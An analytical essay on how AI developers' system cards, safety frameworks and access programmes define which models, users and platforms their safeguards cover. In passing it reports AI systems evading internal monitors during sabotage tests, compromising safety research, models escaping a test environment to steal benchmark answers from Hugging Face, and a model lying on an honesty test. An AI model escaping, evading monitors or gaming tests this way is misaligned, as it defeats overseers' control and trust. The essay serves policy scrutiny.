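Thresholds are a useful way to organise a report, but they describe what a model can do, and a classifier may screen for less. For example, Opus 4's classifiers screen only for biological threats, although the threshold behind them covers all of CBRN. A reader can therefore learn from a heading such as "CBRN" or "biological and chemical" which danger the company assessed, but not whether every safeguard in the card covers all of it.

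OpenAI's Astra card has one of the better scope statements. The company monitors Astra for misalignment, meaning signs that the model itself is doing something it shouldn't, and applies this monitoring to "all tool-using inference involved in our external deployment of Astra". The statement identifies the control, the model, the kind of use and the share of that use covered. It excludes chats in which Astra uses no tools, which is probably sensible, since a model that can only write text has fewer ways to do damage on its own. The overview also mentions "universal monitoring" of OpenAI's internal development and deployment of Astra and similar models. "Universal" is a little too strong, because the card later specifies that these internal safeguards also apply to all tool-using inference.

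The card also shows that wide coverage does not guarantee good performance. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Readers need to know both that monitoring of tool use is complete and that the model has become harder to monitor, and the card reports both.

Some protections depend on how the company classifies the user. OpenAI applies stricter rules on topics such as eating disorders and sexual content to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. A 15-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult would get the adult rules, so the protection is designed for all minors but in deployment covers only those OpenAI recognises. Similarly, the company has trained Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk, which does not cover dangerous users who haven't been flagged.

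When controls run in sequence, a coverage claim may be true of only the first. According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI's two-stage monitor for biology and cybersecurity ran on every conversation with GPT-5.6. But only the first stage, a fast classifier, runs on every conversation, and the second, a reasoning model, receives only those the classifier flags. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations and the reasoning model blocks 90% of those. The system then blocks 81% of harmful conversations, and more than half of the ones it misses (10 of every 19) never reach the reasoning model. A company that published only the reasoning model's 90% would be reporting its performance on flagged conversations, not on all harmful ones.

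Access programmes also limit what a safeguard claim covers, because a statement about what "the model" refuses then describes only what it refuses for the general public. OpenAI designed the GPT-5.6 safeguards so that it could keep the most sensitive biology and cybersecurity capabilities for trusted defenders after the public release. Before it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work first.

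xAI and Meta offer older and simpler examples. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025), the company describes training the model to refuse requests that may lead to foreseeable harm, especially those that make CBRN or cyber weapons easier to obtain. Like all refusal training, this applies on every product. But "especially" leaves the outer edge of the protection vague, and xAI ran its tests on a near-final version of the model, not on the released one.

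Fortune reported in 2025 that safety experts had criticised Meta's card for Llama 4, which was about as short as the one Google had just published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more basic difference between Meta and the others is that anyone can download Llama 4 and run it on their own machines. A classifier on Meta's own products does not cover those copies, which have one only if the person running the model adds it. Anthropic warns in a footnote to its policy that it may be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass the required safeguard tests once the weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards through further training.

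### Tests with the safeguards on and off

A test result in a system card can mislead readers who don't know which safeguards were running. OpenAI ran its main tests of how Astra handles harmful requests without the safeguards that surround the model in production. It did the same for jailbreaks, and warns that the results measure "one layer of robustness". But it left the age-specific protections on for the tests on users under 18. Both choices are reasonable, since the harmful-request tests are about the model and the age tests are about what a teenager would experience, but they mean that two percentages in the same card can describe systems with different protections.

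SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the configuration can matter. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested several versions of the model before its release, all with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One test measures whether an AI agent will help someone get around the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders.

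With full production safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in this test. A version with no biological safeguards refused none and scored 69.8% on the task, so the model was capable of doing it. In an early version, OpenAI had switched off the surrounding classifiers but kept the model's own training. That version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same condition. In some cases it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and went on helping, which SecureBio considered risky because the same help could work on a harmful sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

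Testing only the production version would have missed this. The statement "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" was true for ordinary users throughout, but in the early version almost entirely because of the classifiers. SecureBio points out that attackers may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak and that OpenAI can disable them for trusted users. For both groups, refusals depend on the model's own training, and the model had almost no trained refusal for this task until OpenAI fixed it.

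SecureBio also qualifies its other figures. Counting only the questions it answered, the early version scored about 61% on a virology test on which experts score 21.6%. SecureBio explains that such scores do not describe the help available to a user under production safeguards. Without that explanation, a reader might think 61% measures how much dangerous virology the public can get from the model.

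The table compares the companies' statements. Its last column gives the limit that seems most important for interpreting each one.

| Company and document | Models | Harms | Users and products | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, launch announcement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | One underlying model under two names | Biology and cybersecurity | Fable for everyone, Mythos for organisations that apply | The protection depends on the product, not the model |
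| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) | Astra, with appendices on Sol, Luna and dots | Misuse, including biology and cybersecurity, and misalignment | Misalignment monitoring on all external tool use; stricter rules for users believed to be under 18 | Many results come from tests without production safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 card (November 2026) | Astra and Sol | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | OpenAI can disable the biology classifiers for trusted users | The two models meet different thresholds |
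| Google, Gemini 4 Argon report (October 2026) | Argon | Includes CBRN and cybersecurity | Separate provision for trusted access | Google released Carbon a month later |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast card (September 2025) | Grok 4 Fast | Serious harm, especially from CBRN and cyber weapons | Refusal training applies on every product | Tests used a near-final version |
| Meta, Llama 4 card (2025) | Llama 4 | Includes CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Anyone can download the model | Whoever runs the model decides whether to add classifiers |

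### What the transparency indices measure

Several groups grade AI companies on what they disclose or how they manage risk. Three such assessments came out in December 2025, and none has a heading for safeguard coverage.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which may be partly because the index added new indicators and companies that year. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A scope statement could help a company on some of these indicators, but the total score does not show whether the company has made one.

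The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, had a panel of independent experts grade eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, got grades in the D range. An expert could mark a company down for running a classifier on only one model, but readers couldn't tell this from the final grade because it combines many judgements.

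The study of frontier safety frameworks that supplied the example of "High" and "Critical" safeguards graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These scores measure what companies have promised to do, so they could reveal, for example, a policy that leaves out internal models, but not a classifier that a company had failed to switch on.

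Of the three, the transparency index is probably the easiest to adapt for judging coverage, because it already uses yes-or-no questions about individual disclosures. It could include a question on whether a company names the models each safeguard runs on. Currently, a company can raise its score by describing a classifier in more detail without running it on more traffic.

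## Vetted users, product tiers and third-party platforms

A request for code that exploits a flaw in a bank's software may come from a criminal or from a security tester the bank has hired. A classifier given only the request cannot distinguish between them. The developer can block both, help both, or find out who its customers are and set their safeguards accordingly. Anthropic and OpenAI now take the third approach for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "block most cyber work" for the general public, while security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks get fewer blocks on the same models.

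The claim "Opus 5.5 blocks most cyber work" is therefore true for some customers and false for others. To make it accurate, the developer would need to state which customers the safeguard applies to and what protections cover everyone else's traffic. For example, it could write, "Opus 5.5 blocks most cyber work for the general public. Customers we have vetted can use it with fewer blocks, and we keep their traffic for 30 days to look for misuse." Developers can easily leave out the part about keeping traffic, and Anthropic found in 2026 that it is hard to keep true.

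### The conditions for an exemption

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires the company to have criteria for when to give trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards, and to demonstrate that other controls provide "equivalent levels of assurance" in those cases. The standard suggests some combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans.

Equivalent assurance is a demanding condition, and a better classifier makes an exemption harder to justify. If a classifier stops 95% of harmful attempts, removing it lets twenty times as many reach the model. To keep the risk from each customer the same, vetting and the other controls have to cut harmful attempts, or their chance of success, to a twentieth. With a classifier that stops 99%, the figure is a hundredth.

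In 2025 Anthropic offered exemptions only to organisations it had an established relationship with. It checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's usage policy. It continued to monitor them and reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on if it saw misuse or use outside the exemption's scope. Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch for stolen API keys (the credentials that let software use a model), particularly keys from exempt organisations.

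There is little published evidence that these measures together provide equivalent assurance. Anthropic considered an attacker who gets approved as a trusted customer or steals such a customer's key, and judged both unlikely because of the vetting, the monitoring and the security it requires of exempt users. It gave no figures for how often vetting fails or how quickly monitoring catches misuse. The public version of its safeguards report is redacted, so the company may have more evidence than it has published.

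Anthropic's two ASL-3 documents also describe the exemption differently. In one, vetted users get "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions". In the other, they use models whose output the real-time classifiers do not restrict, which sounds much broader. A reader could not tell from these descriptions whether any classifier still applied to a vetted vaccine laboratory.

### One model, two names and several sets of safeguards

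Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the clearest current example of tiered access. They share one underlying model and one price. Anyone can use Fable, while security teams apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program and biomedical researchers apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

The names "Fable" and "Mythos" are useful, but "Mythos" has not always meant one set of safeguards. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its security partners. It also planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a few researchers, who would keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic called the researchers' version Fable 5 with safeguards removed in one part of the announcement and Mythos 5 in another.

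The cybersecurity exemption now has three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorised break-ins and the development of attack tools. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government. The tiers apply to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos, so Opus 5.5 alone has four levels of cybersecurity protection, including the public one.

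Every tier has some restrictions. For example, Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in all of them. Cycode, a security company in the programme, likewise says that vetted users can unlock dual-use work but that activities such as writing ransomware stay blocked.

The checks are much lighter for the lowest access tier than for the highest. An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID, a description of the work and, if Anthropic asks, a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A company's own attack team applying for Red Team Access must provide evidence of its security programme and its testers' experience, and attest to background checks and controls on its devices. Stricter checks for higher tiers are sensible, but "vetted" covers both cases, so readers learn little from a claim that only vetted users have reduced safeguards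 unless it names the tier.

### Which results apply to which product

A test result for Mythos or Fable carries over to the other only if the safeguards that differ between them did not affect it. The June announcement contains some results that carry over and some that do not. For example, Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. That result is not evidence that Mythos 5 is safe, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model.

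Even the Fable result needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic ran the test in a mode that blocked dangerous requests outright, whereas the launched product passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers could still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give. The test also did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Anthropic examined evasion separately in a bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

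Anthropic applied its alignment results in the opposite direction, from Mythos 5 to Fable 5. It measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, for example by deceiving people, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That seems right for requests that Fable answers itself, but the inference has to cover bad results too. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, highlights one such result, the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Fable's additional classifiers screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so there is little reason to expect them to fix this.

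Simula's researchers also criticised a background measure that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. By contrast, Anthropic promised to notify users whenever Fable passed a request to Opus. Customers can work out which safeguards apply to them only if the company also discloses those that operate without notice.

For the November release, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* labels its performance results fairly clearly. Scores are for Fable with safeguards on unless marked otherwise. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of hacking scenarios, 89.6% on rediscovering known software vulnerabilities and 85.1% on a protein design task. Anthropic attributes the gaps between the two products to Fable's safeguards. On a scientific research test with both scores reported, the two were close, at 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos.

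A business buying Fable should not expect it to match the three Mythos scores. The scores are still useful to a regulator because they indicate what an attacker would gain from a stolen Mythos account.

OpenAI has comparable arrangements. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) lists the company's April 2026 posts on its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and a TechCrunch report from later that month that OpenAI was restricting access to its Cyber model. OpenAI has since published a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber, which at least gives readers an obvious place to look for that model's safeguards. In biology, OpenAI has the 2025 programme for approved life scientists and the option to disable GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers for trusted users.

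### The same model through a cloud provider

Many businesses get Claude through the cloud platform where they already run their other software, rather than from Anthropic. These platforms include Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Because another company then operates part of the system, the safeguards do not necessarily come with the model.

The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to document how a model meets every criterion, even on a partner's platform with different safeguards. In a few lines of a public table, Anthropic reported that classifiers and access controls were consistent across platforms, but that offline monitoring and the rapid repair of jailbreaks had unspecified technical differences. Those differences might be as trivial as a different log format, or they might mean that monitoring on one platform covered much less. Anthropic kept the details internal for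 confidentiality but said it regularly tests whether its safeguards perform consistently across products.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models whose capabilities call for extra data-handling rules, including every Fable and Mythos model since June 2026, and states that these rules "follow the model" onto all the cloud platforms. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that prompts and answers stay with Amazon for Bedrock customers and with Google for customers of its platform, while Anthropic handles them for its direct customers.

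Exemptions also vary by platform. On Google's platform, an administrator who wants vetted access must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Anthropic's table of platforms lists all three cybersecurity tiers for Bedrock, but access there requires a new monitoring system that was not yet available when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2. A reader who took "all" literally would have thought Bedrock customers could already get these exemptions.

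People can also reach a model through a product that another company has built on it. This could spread an exemption well beyond the company that Anthropic vetted, so by default an exempt company may use its access only for its own security work and needs separate approval to serve clients. Anthropic approves services in which the company's staff use Claude and hand over finished work, and some defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model. It does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

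When a developer releases a model's weights openly, as with Llama 4, it cannot vet users or withdraw their access, and deployers have to supply the classifiers and monitoring. The developer's safety claim can then rest only on what the model is unable to do, or on refusal training that users may remove. Anthropic warned of a similar problem when a company keeps the weights but lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation.

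### When the company keeps no record

Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital or law firm may need this to meet its confidentiality duties. The developer can still run a blocking classifier on this traffic but cannot monitor the conversations later. In the formula for sampled monitoring, p is zero for this traffic, so a better detector makes no difference.

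This matters because, as Anthropic convincingly explains, some misuse may be visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt in the hope that one works. Each request may look harmless on its own, and the pattern appears only when they are read together. Anthropic also gives espionage and data extortion as examples.

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to be kept for 30 days, both on its own services and on other companies' platforms. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and the system logs each access. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

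Businesses objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raised one concern, that safety monitoring had come close to "potential government visibility" into customers' data. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own cloud. Until it arrives, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal business applications.

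*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported this as the company backing away from its rule. The headline slightly overstates the change, since 30 days is still the default. But Anthropic's own help pages are almost as easy to misread. The one on retention states at the top that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, and mentions the exception only further down.

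The exception matters more for Mythos. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, which sets out the cybersecurity programme's rules, required every member to have data retention on. Companies with zero retention could set up a separate workspace for the programme. The current version still states that retention is required for everyone enrolled, but its next sentence lets organisations with an exemption use the programme without retention for internal work. Eligible members that already had zero retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until the new system is available.

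| Customer | Real-time safeguards | Stored prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business using Fable 5.2 | Full cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Kept for 30 days |
| Eligible business using Fable 5.2 with zero retention | Full cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Not kept |
| Vetted security team using Mythos 5.2 | Fewer cybersecurity blocks, depending on tier | Kept for 30 days |
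| Eligible vetted security team using Mythos 5.2 with zero retention | Fewer cybersecurity blocks, depending on tier | Not kept until the new system is available |
| Vetted life scientists using Mythos 5.2 | Fewer biology blocks | Kept for 30 days by default |

The security team with zero retention has fewer blocks and no stored record for monitoring. In 2025 Anthropic gave continued monitoring as one reason it thought exemptions were safe, and the standard listed log retention as a possible substitute for classifiers. That standard was written for CBRN weapons, so Anthropic is not necessarily breaking a rule by doing otherwise in cybersecurity. These customers may also be large, well-run companies that an attacker would find hard to impersonate. But if someone steals an employee's access, the remaining protections are the model's own refusals, the blocks that apply in every tier and the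 customer's security. A public claim that Anthropic monitors its vetted users would need to exclude this group.

Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will no longer let them use long-lived keys. These rules make a stolen key less useful but don't protect against an employee who misuses legitimate access.

### What to disclose about exemptions

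Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping the names of exempt customers secret. If stolen keys from exempt organisations are worth more than ordinary ones, which is presumably why Anthropic watches for them, a public list of those organisations would show thieves whom to target. The risk is probably greatest for small laboratories, which may have a valuable key but few people to guard it.

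Many of the names are already public. ITPro identified Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among the companies with early access to Mythos. Cycode and ArmorCode both announced their membership of the Cyber Verification Program, and SecurityBrief US reported ArmorCode's access. AppSec Santa's list includes an email security company that advertises itself as the first of its kind in the programme. For these firms, vetted access is a selling point, and their announcements weaken the case for keeping their own names secret. But they chose to disclose their access, and a developer shouldn't make that choice for a vaccine laboratory that would rather stay unnoticed.

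The argument for secrecy does not extend to the number of exemptions, because knowing it would help a thief very little. The number is useful to everyone else because risk grows with the number of holders. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each holder has a 0.5% chance each year of losing control of its access, independently of the others. The chance that at least one holder loses control in a year is about 22% with 50 holders and about 63% with 200. These holder counts come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first programme for restricted access to Mythos. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that the programme started with about 50 organisations in April 2026 and was expanding to about 200.

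The number of organisations in a tier also doesn't show how many people use it. Red Team Access allows up to 75 approved users in each organisation and Specialized Access up to 25, so 100 organisations with Red Team Access could mean 7,500 people. Defense Access has no default limit, and on a Team plan the exemption applies to every user, including any who do no security work. A useful disclosure would therefore give the number of organisations and users in each tier. It would also count non-customers, such as contractors, who work without the usual classifiers.

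Anthropic states publicly which certificates count toward an application, how long a decision should take and which activities remain forbidden. Its published account of the tiers and approval process does not include the number of members, rejected applicants or users with zero retention. In the same account, Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, but not how often it has done so.

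The number of withdrawals would be hard to interpret on its own, because a company that had withdrawn access from nobody might have vetted its customers well or might not be looking for misuse. If the company also published the number of members and the share of their traffic it can monitor, outsiders would have some evidence about whether vetting and monitoring are an adequate substitute for the classifiers.

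## When a control is required, narrowed or withdrawn

Safety frameworks consist largely of companies' promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, the company must upgrade its protections to the "Required Safeguards" when a model reaches a "Capability Threshold".

The condition that triggers a control affects coverage as much as the control does, because a model that doesn't meet the condition can go without the control. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated "High" for dangerous biological capabilities needs security controls against theft and safeguards against misuse by outside users. A model rated High only for AI self-improvement needs just the security controls. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs both, and if OpenAI uses it internally on a large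 scale, it also needs safeguards against misalignment, in case the model tries to get around human control.

A framework also needs a rule for models that might meet the condition. Anthropic treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it, so the controls cover more models when tests are inconclusive.

However, meeting the condition does not guarantee the safeguard. An internal group at OpenAI recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework requires and which it only allows or encourages. The conclusion in the title may be a little strong, since a company that openly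 ignored its framework would damage its reputation and risk a fine under California's SB 53, but the framework does leave the final decision to OpenAI.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that can work on long tasks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, objected that the safeguards against misalignment were missing.

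The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. In the cell describing the risks of a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI writes that models able to bypass its sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise its ability to track and mitigate every other risk. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. The next cell lists the safeguards and does not mention autonomy. It reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by "for large-scale internal deployment".

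The Midas Project's argument, with its unstated steps filled in, goes like this:

1. The framework requires misalignment safeguards if OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
3. OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale.
4. OpenAI did not have misalignment safeguards of the required standard.
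5. Therefore, OpenAI broke its framework.

OpenAI's reply can be set out the same way:

1. The misalignment safeguards are there to stop a model from escaping OpenAI's control.
2. According to the framework, that risk arises when High cybersecurity capability occurs in conjunction with long-range autonomy.
3. The safeguards are therefore mandatory only for models that have both.
4. GPT-5.3-Codex did not demonstrate long-range autonomy.
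5. Therefore, OpenAI did not have to apply them.

OpenAI's own card supports much of the Midas Project's case. The company was monitoring internal use of its coding models only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report that the framework calls for. The scale of internal use is an inference, but a fair one, since OpenAI described the monitoring system as large-scale. The remaining question is whether the condition in the risk cell also applies to the safeguards cell.

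In a note in the card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had only recently noticed the problem. It wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both long-range autonomy and High cybersecurity capability. That is reasonable, since there is little reason to require a safeguard against a risk that cannot arise.

But the framework's appendix on misalignment counts against OpenAI's reading. It says a developer could show that its safeguards are sufficient by claiming, among other things, that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. If the duty applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never make that claim about a model subject to it. The appendix makes more sense if the duty applies to every model with High cybersecurity capability and OpenAI can meet it by proving that a particular model lacks autonomy. A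 separate table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that have long-range autonomy and are High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the duty in the cybersecurity row adds little.

The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the document better, although OpenAI may well have intended the other one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode as saying of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". But Stein-Perlman had called the trigger for these safeguards ambiguous in August 2025, six months before anyone had a stake in this case. He did not explain why, but his remark is some evidence that OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity afterwards.

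If the duty applies, OpenAI has to produce evidence that the model lacks autonomy. Under the other reading, it can carry on until someone shows that the model is autonomous. The difference matters because OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The company told Nolan that these proxy tests and its internal experts had found no such capability.

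The other evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. However, it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

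OpenAI also handled the two halves of its condition differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been mandatory even under its own reading of the condition.

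A reader who sees "activating the associated safeguards" in the card's introduction will assume that OpenAI has activated all of them. The explanation of why one set was missing comes near the end, in a section on internal deployment. OpenAI could have avoided much of this confusion by writing "activating the associated safeguards against misuse" in the introduction and adding a sentence on misalignment.

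### What happened next

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Writing from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

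In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that they apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, recalled OpenAI's February argument about autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now". The incident shows how quickly a condition that a company considers unmet can be met, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because these were newer models.

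In a less dramatic case that summer, OpenAI reported that an internal model built to work autonomously for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI caught the problem because it had limited and monitored the model's use, and it paused access while it improved the safeguards. The monitoring was therefore useful before the tests could show a need for it.

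In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools. The new rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which OpenAI had concluded might be at the Critical level, monitoring must cover all use with tools. An outsider with access to the records could check these conditions much more easily than one based on long-range autonomy, because they mostly depend on which model is running and whether it has tools.

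In February, OpenAI promised to make the framework's meaning more explicit in future versions. It was still rewriting the document in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Someone who read only the April 2025 framework would not have known how OpenAI interpreted it.

Anthropic faced a similar doubt in February and handled it better. Its policy required a written case on misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than an earlier one. A report takes less work than a new layer of safeguards, so the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI.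 But readers could at least see Anthropic's reasoning about the risk, so they did not have to rely on its judgement that the condition was unmet.

Other companies have also argued over what triggers their controls. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, saying that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. At Google the dispute was over what counts as a new model. Google had promised to run new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that it had run more.

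### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Anthropic narrowed a control, its ASL-3 Security Standard, in May 2025 by changing a footnote. The standard sets out how well the company must protect model weights and against whom. Anthropic's policy lists criminal hackers, corporate spies and "internal employees" among the attackers the standard must stop. Until then, the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy, effective May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to the standard.

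Anthropic classifies insiders as "sophisticated" or "basic" by their access, not their skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic. The main text of the policy still includes internal employees among the attackers in scope, but after the change this covers only the employees who are worst placed to steal the weights.

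Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, one for each kind of capability that triggers the standard. For CBRN weapons, it worried about many people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the relatively few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk. For models that automate AI research, it worried mainly that they would sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require stealing weights.

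Stein-Perlman called the exclusion "dubious". He thought the exclusion probably applied to many insiders, and that a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, who can hack an insider. He also noted that Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, "presumably because Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard".

Anthropic's argument about numbers has a gap, because a single dishonest engineer could cause the situation it was worried about. Stein-Perlman wanted strong security against criminals partly because they might publish stolen weights, which would let any number of people run the model without classifiers. Theft may still be less likely than a jailbreak, which would justify spending less on preventing it, but not excluding the people best placed to steal the weights.

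His point about hacked insiders is harder to assess. Criminal groups and corporate spies stayed in scope, so the standard presumably still covers a gang that steals an engineer's password, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that bribes the engineer.

Stein-Perlman's explanation of the timing is a guess, and the company may instead have noticed that the requirement was unnecessary only when it had to demonstrate compliance. Even so, a company that relaxes a standard days before it applies should expect people to suspect the worse motive. It can respond to that suspicion by stating whether it would have met the old version. The changelog does not include this information.

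### What changelogs and redlines can tell a reader

Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy before they take effect and to record them in a changelog. It recorded the insider exclusion there and on a public page of updates, which also provides a redline (a copy of the policy with the changes marked). This is good practice because it made the exclusion easy to find, which allowed Stein-Perlman to criticise it.

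Publishing the change was not enough to inform people who rely on the headline claim. "ASL-3 Security" covered fewer attackers on May 14 than on May 13, but the name stayed the same. A customer who had looked up the standard in April had no reason to check it again when Anthropic announced in May that Opus 4 met it. Anthropic could have warned that customer by putting the change next to the claim, for example by saying that Opus 4 met "the ASL-3 Security Standard as revised this month, which excludes employees who can get access to the weights".

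On its updates page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and named the groups it excluded, but did not define "sophisticated". A reader would have had to find the footnote in the policy to learn that the word referred to access.

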